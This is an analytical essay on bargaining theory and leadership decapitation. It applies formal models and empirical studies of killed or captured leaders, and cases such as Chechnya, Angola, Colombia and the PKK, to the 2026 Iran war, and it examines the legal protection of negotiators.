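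In Powell's account, the two sides can keep making concessions of this kind without going to war, as long as each one changes the odds of winning only a little. Bargaining breaks down when a single concession shifts the odds suddenly and by a fairly large amount. If war would destroy a fifth of the prize, for example, the concession would have to change the chance of winning by at least 25 percentage points. A leader who would never agree to expose himself all at once might therefore accept disarming in stages.

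### Evidence from states, voters and armed groups

Strong states make most of their demands on much weaker ones, and the demands often fail. *Goliath's Curse* (Sechser 2010) attributes this to the weak state's fear of further demands. A target that gives in easily shows that it can be pushed, so it may fight a war it expects to lose in order to discourage them. If a leader sees a 50 percent chance that A will later demand another 0.2, he concedes 0.1 less today.

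In later work, Sechser found that targets resist more often when the challenger is nearby, has attacked them before and can project power over a distance. Iran's leaders saw all three in Israel in 2026, although its aircraft and agents had to make up for the distance between the two countries. Sechser acknowledged that the association in his data can't prove that fear of later demands caused the resistance.

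To test cause and effect more directly, Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, ran a survey experiment with 1,028 Americans in March 2018. Respondents read about an imaginary crisis in 2025 in which China demanded that the United States recognise its claim to islands administered by Japan. Some read that China had the stronger forces in the region, and others that the United States did. Some also read that China had kept an earlier territorial deal with Vietnam, and others that it had later demanded more territory from Vietnam.

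Chinese superiority raised belief in the threat by about 0.4 points on a five-point scale and lowered belief in China's promise by about 0.2. Greater power therefore still helped China overall. A record of sticking to deals raised belief in the promise by about a third of a point without weakening the threat, and it made respondents about 13 percent less willing to resist.

That last result may not carry over to a hunted leader. The typical respondent thought China was about as likely as not to act on its threat, so the threat could still become more convincing. Cebul and colleagues point out that when a threat is already highly credible, extra power may do little except weaken the assurance. After February 2026 no Iranian leader needed further proof that Israel could and would kill him. I would expect each additional demonstration to reduce trust more than it increased fear, but a survey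 of Americans advising an imaginary president, with none of their own lives at risk, is thin support for that.

Pauly cites research by Andrew Miller, which found that when the International Criminal Court indicts someone, armed groups linked to that person at first attack civilians much less. If the court doesn't then lift the indictment, the attacks return to their earlier level. The accused seem to respond to a personal threat as long as they think they can end it by behaving better. Prison is a milder threat than being killed, and the court wasn't asking anyone to surrender, but the pattern is what the formula predicts when q_d turns out to be as high as q_w.

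In the WannaCry attack of 2017, hackers linked to North Korea locked files on 230,000 computers and demanded $300 to $600 for each. Victims had almost no assurance that paying would get their files back, and after a week only about 300 had paid.

A leader who expects to be killed whether or not he accepts the other side's terms may escalate rather than just refuse them. Defense Priorities (2025), an American think tank, writes that someone who believes he'll be shot regardless may "make a desperate grab for the gun".

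### A deal that may not outlast its signer

A also has reason to be wary of a deal, because the leader who signs it may be dead in a month and his successor may not honour it.

Let a deal hold with probability h. If it fails, the war resumes and A is worse off by d than if it had never stopped, because in the meantime B's commanders have scattered and changed their phones, and its air defences are working again. A then gets x with probability h and 0.5 − d with probability 1 − h. It accepts only if this average is at least 0.5, which means

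x ≥ 0.5 + d(1 − h)/h

With d at 0.1, A wants at least 0.60 if the deal has an even chance of holding and at least 0.80 if the chance is one in four. A leader who is hard to find and safe after a deal concedes at most 0.74, so no deal is possible in the second case. Only a badly frightened leader who fully trusted the other side, with a limit of 0.90, could still reach one.

Being easy to find also lowers h. Suppose there is a 60 percent chance that somebody kills the signer while the agreement is meant to be in force, and a 20 percent chance that his successor would keep to it. The deal then holds with probability 1 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.52. The killer could be A, but could also be an ally of A that dislikes the deal or a rival at home, so A would have to demand more even if it sincerely wanted the signer to live.

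The same thing happens in Powell's account of commitment problems, where A's advantage is greatest today and would shrink during a pause. He traces preventive wars, first strikes and fights over strategic ground to one mechanism, in which war follows when power is about to shift by more than peace would save. In his model of a rising rival, if war destroys a fifth of the prize and both sides care enough about the future, a state will attack now to prevent a shift of more than 25 percentage points in the chance of winning. In most wars, a ceasefire that let an enemy's leaders go into hiding probably wouldn't cause a shift that large. It's more plausible where finding leaders is the stronger side's main strength.

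Scott Wolford's *The Turnover Trap* (2007) models bargaining with a state whose successive leaders differ in how much they are willing to suffer. Each leader knows this only about himself, and his chance of losing office depends on how he bargains and how any war goes. By the time a war has lasted a year, A has a fair idea of how much the current leader is willing to suffer. If A kills him, it loses the benefit of that knowledge, because his successor may be willing to suffer more or less.

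The successor's limit might be 0.9 if the strike has terrified him, or 0.7 if it hasn't. A can ask for 0.7 and be sure of getting it, or ask for 0.9 and get a war worth 0.5 if it has misjudged him. Asking for 0.9 gives A more on average whenever A thinks the chance that he is frightened is above one half. So an attacker that believes its strikes frighten successors will press him hard, and it may be wrong nearly half the time.

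The new leader has a reason to look tougher than he is, because whatever he concedes at the start will shape every later demand. In *Same as the Old Boss*, Wolford, Cathy Xuanxuan Wu and Amanda Licht find that some changes of leader are more dangerous than others, because this trap requires both real doubt about the newcomer's resolve and an expectation that the two sides will keep dealing with each other. Whether both conditions hold depends partly on how he came to power and on his country's political system. Licht told Binghamton University that it is a trap because neither leader wants the fight, but the rival is too tempted to squeeze a weak newcomer. A leader who takes over because the enemy has just killed his predecessor seems to be a bad case, although these models cover turnover in general and weren't built around assassination.

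Wolford has also written about leadership turnover as a commitment problem, which would remain even if everyone knew everything about the successor. An incumbent can't bind the leader who follows him. If A expects a more hostile successor, an agreement with the friendlier incumbent is worth less to it, and it may prefer to fight while the incumbent's side is weak.

The successor may also need the war to stay in power. Powell models a country in which the ruling faction must leave its rivals a minimum share of the state's resources. Suppose B has a 0.4 chance of winning, war destroys a fifth of the prize, and the rivals' minimum is a fifth of whatever B has. B as a whole would settle for 0.32 of the prize, and A would leave it up to 0.52. Now suppose the ruling faction would keep power with probability 0.9 if it fought and won, but only 0.5 if it made peace. It would then demand at least 0.47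 for B, which leaves about a quarter of the original bargaining range. If its probability of keeping power after making peace were only 0.4, it would demand 0.54, which is more than A would concede, so no deal would be possible.

Leaders who take over in the middle of a war, and whose claim to office rests on fighting it, could easily face odds like that. In Powell's model, a side that expects to win has a stronger incentive to fight, so the incentive should be weaker for a successor whose army has no hope of winning.

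### If the chance to strike will come again

A leader who has been located will soon move, the source may be lost, and the chance may not come again, so officers can make a strong case for firing. In this respect, holding back resembles giving up a first strike, which Powell treats as handing the advantage to the other side. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) object that the theory doesn't explain how fighting resolves the commitment problem. The objection applies with some force to leaders, since a killed leader's successor is no better able to make a binding promise than he was.

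Software that can find a leader week after week ought to weaken the case for firing now, because A can talk first and lose little if it will get another chance to fire. This is probably the best argument that data fusion is good for peace, and it can be quantified.

Suppose a strike on the enemy leader improves A's position by 0.1 but ends any hope of a deal, and a deal is worth 0.2 more to A than war. If A holds fire, talks succeed with probability m. If they fail, A gets another chance to strike with probability r. Waiting is worth 0.2m + 0.1(1 − m)r, and striking at once is worth 0.1. If m is 0.3, A does better to wait when r is above 0.57. Steady access to the leader's cameras and guards might well put r above that level, but an informant's one-off tip would not.

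A's ability to find the leader again makes waiting less risky but also makes talks less likely to succeed, so m and r are not independent. A leader who knows that his enemy can find him at any time has a high q_d, and is therefore less likely to sign. If that cuts the chance of successful talks from 0.3 to 0.1, A should wait only if it is at least 89 percent sure of finding him again.

The available evidence on Iran supports the argument up to a point. Israel held off from bombing Khamenei's regular meetings before the war of June 2025, which would have been harder if officials had expected to lose track of him for good. In February 2026, however, the attackers changed the time of their attack to hit one particular meeting. They could expect to find Khamenei again, but perhaps not with so many of his colleagues.

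An attacker may also lose the ability to find a leader once it strikes. Mojtaba Khamenei gave up electronic devices after the strike that killed his father. If Israel's count of the dead is roughly right, lower-ranking officials were less careful or less lucky, and attackers could still find and kill them. So being able to find a top leader repeatedly seems to give an attacker a reason to wait before the first strike, but much less of one afterwards.

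Waiting has other costs that software does not reduce, such as keeping an air force within range. Powell discusses this pressure in general terms and quotes a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower worried that the expense of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely would "drive us to war". In the example above, with m at 0.3 and r at 0.9, waiting is worth 0.123 and striking 0.1, so A should strike if keeping the aircraft on station costs more than 0.023 of the prize.

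A state may have reason to wait out a rival leader regardless of how easy he is to find. PoliSciData's *When Leadership Uncertainty Encourages Peace* summarises research in which a likely change of leader in a rival state makes peace more attractive, even if peace has serious drawbacks, because the rival may need less deterring later. By that reasoning, Khamenei's enemies had good grounds to wait for him to die naturally, since he was 86. But they may have doubted that his successor would be any easier to deal with.

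### What the model leaves out

Outsiders can only guess how much a leader values his own life. Khamenei may have valued his little, since he reportedly had bunkers and wasn't in them. If that value is close to zero, neither surveillance nor assurances will change what a leader accepts, and for someone who welcomes martyrdom the effects may even be reversed. Attackers will find it hard to tell such a person from one who merely talks that way, because both have the same reasons to appear unafraid.

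In the formula, one man decides for B, but many governments need the consent of several people. If three people must agree and their limits are 0.90, 0.85 and 0.50, B's limit is 0.50. Frightening the first two does not change that limit, and a strike that kills one of them could bring in a successor whose limit is below 0.50.

These examples assume that A's own leaders face no personal risk. If B could find them too, the same reasoning would make them readier to settle, provided that they trusted B afterwards. The examples also hold the probabilities of winning fixed, although a campaign that kills commanders will change them. Finally, they leave out revenge. The killing of Mojtaba Khamenei's father probably affects his willingness to sign directly, not only through his estimate of q_d.

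The formula for A's minimum assumes that a failed deal hurts A without helping B, but a pause that lets B recover would presumably do both. If B gained the same 0.1 that A lost, B's leader would promise more, since he would have to keep the promise only if the deal held. At h = 0.25, his limit would rise from 0.70 to 1.0, above A's minimum of 0.80, and a range of acceptable deals would reappear. But these deals would rest on very generous promises from someone who thinks he probably won't have to keep them, and A, knowing this, might reasonably want something up front.

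## What happened after earlier leaders were killed or captured?

Bargaining theory gives reasons why a leadership strike might help a settlement and why it might prevent one. The theory can be checked against past cases, because governments have killed or captured hundreds of rebel or terrorist leaders since 1970, along with a much smaller number of heads of state. Scholars who have studied these cases disagree, sometimes flatly. Most examined whether the group survived, how often it attacked or whether the fighting stopped, and very few examined whether anyone signed a peace agreement.

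### Losing sides lose leaders

A rebel army in retreat has fewer safe places to sleep and more deserters willing to talk, so its leader is easier to find. If the war ends soon after he is killed, the retreat may have caused both his death and the end of the war. This selection problem can make killing leaders look effective even if it has no effect.

Imagine 100 civil wars in which killing the rebel leader has no effect on whether the war ends. In 50 of them the rebels are losing, and each war has a 60 percent chance of ending this year. In the other 50 the rebels are strong, and the chance is 10 percent. The government gets close enough to attempt a killing in 40 of the wars that the rebels are losing and in 10 of the others, and 40 percent of its attempts succeed.

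| Rebel leader | Wars with losing rebels | Wars with strong rebels | Wars that end this year | Share that end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Killed | 16 | 4 | 10 | 50% |
| Survived an attempt | 24 | 6 | 15 | 50% |
| Never attacked | 10 | 40 | 10 | 20% |

Killing leaders had no effect on whether wars ended when the killed leaders are compared only with those who survived an attempt, which is the correct comparison. Wars ended in 50 percent of cases after a killing and in 31 percent of all other cases, but that 19-point difference was not an effect of the killings.

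*Hit or Miss?* (2009), by the economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken, compares successful and failed assassination attempts on national leaders. Governments and assassins choose when to strike, but whether they hit depends a good deal on luck. In November 1939 Hitler left a Munich beer hall 13 minutes before a bomb went off near the spot where he had been speaking. In 1916 a team working for the US Army reportedly poisoned the breakfast coffee of the Mexican rebel Pancho Villa, who drank at least half of it but became only slightly ill.

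Comparing hits with misses works only if luck decides which attempts succeed. Suppose that in the invented wars half of all attempts succeed against losing rebels but only a tenth against strong ones. Then 57.6 percent of wars end after a hit and 44.5 percent after a miss, so a tactic with no effect again appears to raise the share of wars that end by 13 percentage points. Data fusion could make this problem more common. If success depends less on last-minute changes of plan and more on how thoroughly a state has broken into the other side's phones and cameras, the states that hit will tend to be those already ahead, and misses will be a poorer guide to what would have happened without a hit.

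### Insurgencies that lost a leader

Patrick Johnston's *Does Decapitation Work?* (2012) applied the method to rebel leaders. Johnston searched news reports for attempts to kill or capture the top leader in 90 counterinsurgency campaigns between 1975 and 2003. He counted only cases in which someone had fired a shot, planted a bomb, or attacked or raided the leader's position, and left out rumoured plots. He found 118 attempts, of which 46 removed the leader.

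A campaign was 27 percentage points more likely to end in a year when the government removed the leader than in a year when it tried and failed, and 32 points more likely to end in a government victory. An average campaign in the data had about a 9 percent chance of ending in any one year, so an extra 27 points would make an ending roughly four times as likely.

The gap between successful and failed attempts could also arise because failed attempts prolong conflicts, for example if a bomb misses a leader but kills his neighbours and drives people to join him. Johnston therefore compared years with successful attempts and years with failed ones to similar years with no attempt. Successful attempts still raised the chance of the conflict ending by 28 percentage points. Failed attempts lowered it by one to three points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

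His results on violence are less certain. In the models that adjust for region and type of attack, deaths were about 86 percent lower in a year with a successful attempt than in a year with a failed one. Without those adjustments, the drop in deaths was not statistically significant, and the number of attacks rose slightly.

Some of the 27 points may also reflect selection, because governments that were already winning may have been more likely to remove the leader. Johnston compared successful and failed attempts on regime type, income, population, army size, terrain and distance from the capital, and only population differed much. But none of these measures who was winning just before the attack. Raids removed the leader 64 percent of the time, against 29 percent for bombs, and a government that can send troops into a rebel camp is probably already doing well. The estimate barely changed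 when he controlled for the type of attack, which is somewhat reassuring, but his data can't distinguish a raid by a winning army from one by a struggling army.

Johnston also answers the usual arguments against such strikes, including that a dead leader becomes a martyr. He replies that a leader's own followers often supply the intelligence used to kill him, so he may be less popular than he looks. That reply is weaker when the intelligence comes from hacked cameras, because finding a leader through his guards' parking habits doesn't show how his followers feel about him.

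Critics also expect a group without a leader to break into small cells that are harder to destroy. Johnston thinks isolated cells struggle to organise large attacks, so the group becomes weaker overall. He may well be right, but such cells would also find it hard to coordinate a ceasefire.

### Militant groups: two opposite answers

In *Targeting Top Terrorists*, Price (2012) studied how long terrorist groups last, using 207 groups from 65 countries that operated between 1970 and 2008. Nearly all had carried out at least four attacks and killed at least one person. He counted 204 cases in which a state or someone else killed or captured a group's top leader, and considered a group to have ended once it had gone two years without an attack.

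Price measures the hazard rate, the chance that a group which has lasted until a given year will end in that year. This rate was 3.6 to 6.7 times as high for groups that had lost a leader, depending on how long he assumed the effect to last. In a model that lets the effect fade, the multiplier is e^(2.17 − 0.073t), where t is time in years. It is about 8.8 at the start, 4.2 after ten years and 2 after twenty, when Price thinks there may be no effect left. He concludes that a state should remove a leader early in a group's life or not expect much.

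Jordan (2019) reaches the opposite conclusion in *Leadership Decapitation*. She examined 1,276 cases of leadership targeting between 1970 and 2016 and found that groups whose leaders had been killed or arrested were no more likely to end than other groups. Targeting leaders of the most active groups was followed by more attacks. She argues that bureaucracy, popular support and a religious or separatist cause let a group survive, because others can do the leader's job and the cause doesn't depend on him to explain it.

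Price and Jordan are partly measuring different things. Price left out everyone below the very top, and Jordan's far larger count for a similar period presumably includes many deputies and commanders. We can learn little from the loss of a deputy about what a group does when nobody is in charge. Price also criticises Jordan's earlier study, from 2009, for counting only collapses within two years. He compares this to judging chemotherapy by its first few weeks, since a group that fell apart in the third year would count against the tactic.

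Other disagreements are harder to reconcile. Price found that religious groups were much more durable than nationalist ones in general but almost five times as likely to end after losing a leader, while Jordan found Islamist groups among the most resilient. Price found that size made no difference, while Jordan found that larger groups held up better. Both found that older groups withstand the loss better and that groups fighting richer states end sooner. The finding about richer states may reflect selection. Johnston's data suggest that richer governments also make more attempts on leaders, so they may outlast their enemies for other reasons and kill some of their leaders along the way.

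The main problem with using this research to study peace is how it defines the death of a group. In Price's data, the FMLN, the guerrilla coalition in El Salvador, ended in 1991 when it signed a peace agreement with the government. A group that the police had wiped out would have been coded the same way. A study built this way can't distinguish a strike that led a group to negotiate from one that left nobody to negotiate with.

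### How the wars ended

Studies of civil wars are more directly relevant. In *Killing Kony*, Tiernay (2015) found that a war is 398 percent more likely to end, or about five times as likely, when a rebel leader is captured or killed. This is close to the fourfold increase implied by Johnston's figures. Many wars still continue after the leader is lost, because most wars are unlikely to end in any given year.

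Tiernay also found that wars are less likely to end while a rebel group's founder leads it, or while the head of state who was in office at the start remains. *Leader Incentives and the Termination of Civil War* (Prorok 2013) offers an explanation close to Goemans's, that leaders blamed for a war have the most to fear from losing it and so gamble on a late recovery. Replacing such a leader may remove the person with the most to lose from peace. This is one of the better arguments for striking a leader, though it applies equally if the leader retires, loses an election or accepts exile.

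Kirssa Cline Ryckman (2020) found in *Lasting peace or temporary calm?* that wars whose rebel leader was killed or captured tended to end through inactivity rather than outright government victory. According to *Is Leadership Decapitation Effective at Sustainably Ending Civil War?*, Peace Science Digest's summary of her article, she identified 54 such killings or captures in civil wars between 1989 and 2014. In 30 of these cases, the war ended that year or the next. She found no meaningful link between removing a leader and a negotiated settlement.

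Ryckman's result on victory contradicts Johnston's. He counted a campaign as a success if it ended on terms favourable to the government, and a rebellion that faded away without winning anything could meet that test. Some of the victories he counted may therefore be what Ryckman calls low activity. The distinction matters because none of the wars in her data that ended in a government victory after the leader's removal broke out again within three years. When a war ended in low activity instead, removing the leader reduced the risk of a new war only slightly.

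Removing a leader can also change whom a group attacks. Max Abrahms and Jochen Mierau, in *Leadership Matters* (2017), compared militant attacks after successful and failed targeted killings in Afghanistan and Pakistan and in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. After a successful killing, groups shifted their violence from military to civilian targets. Abrahms and Mierau's preferred explanation is that lower-ranking members attack easier targets once the leader is no longer restraining them. If so, the group has lost some of the control over its members that it would need to keep a ceasefire, and its attacks on civilians make it harder for the other government to defend talks in public.

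How a successor is chosen seems to matter more than the change of leader itself. *Conflict negotiations and rebel leader selection*, which covers civil wars from 1989 to 2011, finds that talks became more likely when a new rebel leader was chosen within the group, for instance by its officers or by an election, but not after leadership changes in general. Being chosen this way gives the government some evidence that the fighters will follow him. *Changing horses in midstream* reports a similar pattern for governments, where a change of leader helped bring about a settlement only if the successor came from inside the regime. Continuity seems to matter more in civil wars because each side has so much doubt that the other will keep its word. In wars between states, outsiders are usually thought to be better at making peace, because they owe nothing to the coalition that wanted the war.

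Erdoğdu (2025), in *Leadership decapitation in civil war*, attributes much of the dispute in this field to scholars measuring different outcomes. They have studied a group's attacks, its survival and the end of the fighting, over different periods and for different kinds of organisation, but have mostly neglected the effect on negotiations. A strike that removes a group's best planners may reduce its attacks but also leave nobody able to accept terms, so its apparent success can depend on which outcome is measured.

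### How much carries over to states?

A rebel group can dissolve as its members go home, but a state that loses its leader still has an army, a treasury, a border and usually a rule for choosing the next leader. Ryckman's most common ending, in which the rebellion dies out without a settlement, is hardly possible in a war between two governments. Johnston's 27 points and Tiernay's 398 percent are therefore weak evidence of what would happen if an air strike killed a president.

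Jones and Olken's study is more relevant, since it concerns national leaders. They found 298 assassination attempts between 1875 and 2004, 59 of which killed the leader. Countries were 13 percentage points more likely to move towards democracy after the assassination of an autocrat than after a failed attempt on one. A leader's assassination tended to make small conflicts worse, and there was weaker evidence that it shortened large ones. Even so, these attacks differ from leadership strikes, because most of the assassins were not acting for a state that wanted something from the victim's successor.

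Research on states that target leaders to win concessions is less encouraging, though it relies mainly on case histories. Johnston quotes the political scientist Robert Pape, who wrote that targeting enemy leaders in wars between states "has never been effective" as a means of coercion. Pape wrote that in 1996, before most of the technology that now makes leaders easier to kill, but there is no obvious reason why that technology would make a successor more likely to concede.

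After the strike on Khamenei, the Middle East specialist Jon Alterman reviewed the record of removing leaders in *Why Decapitation Will Not Solve the United States' Iran Problem*, published by CSIS. He cites Alexander Downes's survey of two centuries of regime change, in which more than 40 percent of states where a foreign power imposed a new regime had a civil war within ten years. Many of these states were probably unstable beforehand, so the figure doesn't show how many of the wars regime change caused. It also covers changes of regime, not the death of a single ruler. Alterman allows for exceptions, such as Panama, which has flourished since the United States removed Manuel Noriega in 1989. He attributes the poor record to the fact that leaders preside over networks of people with money, guns and everything to lose, who generally survive the leader.

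Suruchi Rajan, a recent graduate writing for a society that favours a restrained US foreign policy, reports in *Killing the Leader, Not the Regime* (2026) that militant groups active for more than forty years almost never collapse after losing a leader, while 29 percent of groups less than ten years old do. She expects states with strong institutions, a united elite and nationalist support to be similarly hard to break. That general pattern is plausible, and the Islamic Republic of Iran, founded in 1979, is more than forty years old. But no one has shown that states become harder to break with age as terrorist groups do, and percentages for small underground organisations can't be used to estimate a government's odds of collapse.

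Rajan recounts an episode that bears more directly on bargaining. By December 2001, American and allied forces had driven the Taliban from their last stronghold in Afghanistan, and the Taliban were prepared to negotiate a surrender. Washington vetoed the deal. The Taliban rebuilt as an insurgency and retook Kabul in 2021. Having someone who can surrender for the losing side does little to end a war if the winner won't accept the surrender.

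The advantage of having a successor who takes charge of a working organisation probably does carry over to states, which generally have better means of producing such a successor than rebels do. This makes a state harder to destroy by killing its leader, and makes it more likely that someone will be left to negotiate with.

### Chechnya and Angola: two deaths followed by agreements

The killing or capture of four rebel leaders eventually led, in each case, to an agreement or a decision to disarm. These cases can show in detail what made that outcome possible, but not how often it happens, because all four ended that way.

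Dzhokhar Dudayev led Chechnya's attempt to leave Russia. On 21 April 1996 Russian missiles killed him while he was talking on a satellite phone, whose signal had reportedly given away his position. His vice-president, Zelimkhan Yandarbiyev, took over and within weeks agreed to a ceasefire in Moscow. It broke down soon after Boris Yeltsin won re-election in July. In August Chechen fighters retook much of Grozny, the capital, and on 31 August Yeltsin's envoy, Alexander Lebed, signed the Khasavyurt accord with the Chechen chief of staff, Aslan Maskhadov. Russia agreed to withdraw its troops, and the two sides put off deciding Chechnya's status until the end of 2001.

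Russia settled because its army had just lost Grozny, and the terms gave the Chechens much of what Dudayev had fought for. His death did not bring Russia better terms, though it may have helped in one respect, since Yeltsin had long refused to meet him but was willing to meet his successor. A study that measures only whether the war ended in the year the leader died would still count the strike as a success.

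Maskhadov was able to sign the accord because he commanded the men doing the fighting, and they stopped when he told them to. A lasting peace also required disarming the other commanders, but he could not control them after he won the presidency in January 1997. Some of them led a raid into neighbouring Dagestan in 1999, and Russia invaded Chechnya again that autumn.

Jonas Savimbi's death comes closest to what advocates of leadership strikes hope for. He founded UNITA, the rebel movement that had fought Angola's government since 1975, and went back to war after losing an election in 1992. Government troops killed him on 22 February 2002. His deputy, António Dembo, died soon afterwards, and UNITA's secretary-general, Paulo Lukamba Gato, took charge. On 4 April, six weeks after Savimbi's death, UNITA's military chief signed a ceasefire. UNITA disarmed and became an opposition party, and the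 war has not resumed.

Savimbi had founded UNITA, which fits Tiernay's results, and he could block a settlement and had broken earlier agreements. His death removed the man most likely to refuse peace. Yet by then UNITA was close to defeat. The army had taken its main strongholds in 1999, United Nations sanctions had cut into its diamond income, and its fighters were hungry. The government could probably have hunted down much of what was left. Instead it offered an amnesty and a place in politics, so the survivors had reason to believe they would live if they surrendered. It also helped that enough of the command remained to pass on the order. If the army had gone on to kill Gato and the generals in those six weeks, the government would have had to make peace with UNITA's units one at a time.

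### Colombia: talks that outlived a leader

Alfonso Cano led the FARC, Colombia's largest guerrilla army, from 2008. By 2011 he and President Juan Manuel Santos had opened a secret channel to explore peace talks. On 4 November 2011 the Colombian military killed him. The FARC's governing body, the secretariat, chose as his successor Rodrigo Londoño, known as Timochenko, who kept the channel open. Exploratory talks began in Havana in February 2012, the two sides agreed on an agenda that August, and they signed a final peace agreement in November 2016.

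Of the four cases, this is the best evidence that a government can kill the leader it is talking to and still get a deal. Several things made a deal easier. A collective secretariat led the FARC and had already replaced its founder, Manuel Marulanda, after he died of natural causes in 2008. The talks were the organisation's policy and not just Cano's. The FARC had also lost about half its fighters since its peak, so Londoño had the same reasons as Cano to negotiate.

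Killing Cano may not have helped bring about the peace agreement. Santos's defenders can argue that it showed the FARC's commanders that none of them was safe, which is consistent with the argument that killing a leader can frighten his successor into concessions. But Cano was already willing to talk, and his death risked bringing in someone who wasn't. Erdoğdu warns that killing a hardliner may strengthen the moderates, while killing a moderate may do the opposite. Colombia still reached an agreement because Cano's successor also wanted to negotiate, though some FARC units rejected it and kept fighting.

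### Turkey: a prisoner who could still give orders

Abdullah Öcalan founded the PKK, the Kurdish movement that began an armed revolt in Turkey in 1984. Turkish agents seized him in Kenya on 15 February 1999, by which time the war had killed nearly 30,000 people. From prison he declared a ceasefire and ordered his fighters to leave Turkey, and the violence subsided. Johnston and Price both mention his capture as an example of a group declining after it lost its leader, but the PKK went back to war in 2004.

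Erdoğdu explains the reversal as a bargain among the state, the organisation and the prisoner. An imprisoned leader has to find out whether his fighters will still obey him and convince the state that they will. A major concession does both, because a leader who has lost control can't get his fighters to make it. Like mobilising an army in a crisis, the concession is a credible signal, but it shows his authority rather than his willingness to fight.

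The concession also hurt the PKK. Turkish forces killed or arrested hundreds of fighters during the withdrawal, and the movement split between those who backed Öcalan's line and those who thought he had betrayed them. Erdoğdu argues that the Turkish government then failed to respond seriously, which left Öcalan with nothing to show for his concessions. He moved towards the hardliners and approved the return to violence. By then, his capture had in effect given the PKK two leaderships, one in prison and one in the field, and any later deal needed the agreement of both.

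A later round of talks began in 2013 and collapsed in 2015. In October 2024 Devlet Bahçeli, a far-right nationalist allied with President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, suggested that Öcalan might go free if he announced the end of the PKK. On 27 February 2025 Öcalan called on the movement to disarm and dissolve. Its commanders declared a ceasefire within days, and in May they announced that a party congress had decided to dissolve the PKK. In July a first group of fighters burned their weapons at a ceremony in northern Iraq.

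Abdullah Öcalan's call was only part of the reason the PKK decided to disband in 2025. Turkish drones had made it very hard for the group to operate inside Turkey, and its field commanders also had to agree. But they would have had a harder time justifying the decision to their members without an instruction from the founder. After 26 years in prison, he was still the one person whom both the peace faction and the hardliners could obey without admitting defeat to each other.

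Price found that killing and capturing leaders both shortened the lives of terrorist groups, and other studies that separate the two find little difference or mixed results. But the two affect negotiations very differently. A prisoner can change sides, bargain for his own release or be kept alive as a pledge of good faith. Because the state directly controls his safety, he can check its assurances more easily than a promise not to fire a missile. He can also use his position to restart the war, as Öcalan did in 2004. If Turkey had carried out Öcalan's 1999 death sentence, he could not have approved that return to violence or told the PKK to dissolve in 2025.

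## Can negotiators be safe from a side that can find them?

The FARC and the PKK could agree to disarm partly because someone was left to speak for them, but anyone who does so is exposed. While Mojtaba Khamenei can stay out of sight and send notes, negotiators have to travel on dates that several governments know, meet foreigners and report home. An enemy hardly needs data fusion to find them, so their safety depends on whether it chooses to attack.

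### What the law covers

The oldest protection for negotiators covers an envoy under a white flag. The Hague Regulations, annexed to the convention *Laws and Customs of War on Land* (1907), set out his rights in articles 32 to 34. They define a *parlementaire* as someone whom one side has authorised to communicate with the other and who approaches with a white flag. The enemy may not harm him or the interpreter, flag-bearer and bugler who come with him. The enemy commander need not always receive him, and may detain him for a time if he abuses his mission. He loses all protection only if there is clear proof that he used his position to provoke or commit treason.

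In the Iran war, mediators carried most of the proposals between Washington and Tehran, and the two presidents signed their memorandum of June 2026 in different countries. This counts against a defence of the white flag cited by the Case Matrix Network, which publishes legal material on war crimes. The commentator it cites grants that the white flag rules may sound anachronistic now that radio has replaced the bugler, but defends them on the ground that negotiation is possible only face to face.

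Henckaerts's *Study on customary international humanitarian law* lists the rules that the Red Cross regards as binding on all parties. Under these rules, commanders may contact the enemy by any means, as long as they do so in good faith, but only a *parlementaire* (an authorized envoy, traditionally carrying a white flag) is inviolable. A negotiator on the phone in Tehran is therefore entitled to good faith from the other person on the call, but has no special protection from an air force that traces it.

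The Convention on Special Missions of 1969 covers envoys whom one state sends to another. It defines a special mission as a temporary one that represents a state and has the consent of the receiving state (United Nations, 1985). The mission's members are inviolable, and the host must take steps to prevent attacks on them. Two missions may meet in a third country that consents. A country that they only pass through must protect them if it knew of the journey in advance and did not object. *Convention on Special Missions* (2019), a background note on a diplomacy blog, counts only 39 parties, and neither the United States nor Israel has ratified the convention. Its duties also fall mainly on host and transit countries, whereas the danger to a negotiator usually comes from somebody else. Hamas cannot send a special mission because it is not a state.

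Another treaty, the United Nations' *Convention on the Prevention and Punishment of Crimes Against Internationally Protected Persons* (1973), requires governments, according to its summary, to make it a crime to murder or kidnap heads of state, foreign ministers and other officials entitled to special protection abroad. Margot Donzé argues in Verfassungsblog's *Does International Law Prohibit the Assassination of State Leaders?* (2026) that its drafters were thinking of attackers who did not work for a state. It also applies only while the official is in a foreign country, so in Tehran it protects neither Abbas Araghchi, Iran's foreign minister, nor Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, the speaker of parliament who led Iran's delegation in 2026. Araghchi is covered whenever he travels abroad, but Ghalibaf would have to qualify as a member of an official mission.

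Donzé concludes that no rule of international law specifically forbids killing a state's leaders. She was answering work by Sophie Duroy and Luca Trenta, who replied that they had meant a norm in the looser sense of a shared expectation that brings stigma on whoever breaks it. Negotiators rely heavily on that kind of norm because few written rules cover them.

### When is a negotiator a lawful target?

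A commander is a lawful target in wartime, and taking part in talks does not change that unless he is under a white flag or has a promise of safe conduct. Politicians are harder to classify. The US military's law-of-war manual allows attacks on a political leader whose responsibilities include operational command of the armed forces. Civilians otherwise lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting. The Red Cross counts an act as direct participation only if it is likely to cause military harm or casualties, would cause them directly, and is meant to help one side against the other.

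The Lieber Institute's *Targeting Hamas's Ismail Haniyeh and Hezbollah's Fuad Shukr* (2024), a legal analysis from West Point, applies these tests to Haniyeh, the head of Hamas's political bureau, who led its team in the Gaza ceasefire talks. It finds him hard to classify as a member of an armed group, and finds too few public facts to settle whether he was taking a direct part in hostilities when he was killed. His work as a negotiator plays almost no part in the reasoning, though it was what mattered most about him to a mediator.

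Killing by perfidy is illegal whoever the victim is. Perfidy means leading an enemy to believe that the law protects him and then betraying that belief, and the standard example is a false offer to negotiate under a white flag. Two Iranian writers argue in *The Assassination of High-Ranking State Officials and Military Commanders* (2026) that using negotiations to eliminate leaders is perfidy and a war crime. The Lieber Institute's test is narrower, and under it Haniyeh's killing was not perfidious, because Israel does not seem to have feigned a protected status. Under that test, letting an enemy think that diplomacy will continue next week is probably an ordinary ruse, like lying about the date of an attack, unless it involves a promise of safe conduct.

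*Constraining Targeting in Noninternational Armed Conflicts* (2013), a law review article, proposes an "implied safe conduct" for an armed group's informal negotiators. The state fighting the group would have to ensure their safety as well as refrain from attacking them. Limiting this protection to named people on particular journeys would largely prevent wanted commanders from gaining it just by calling themselves negotiators.

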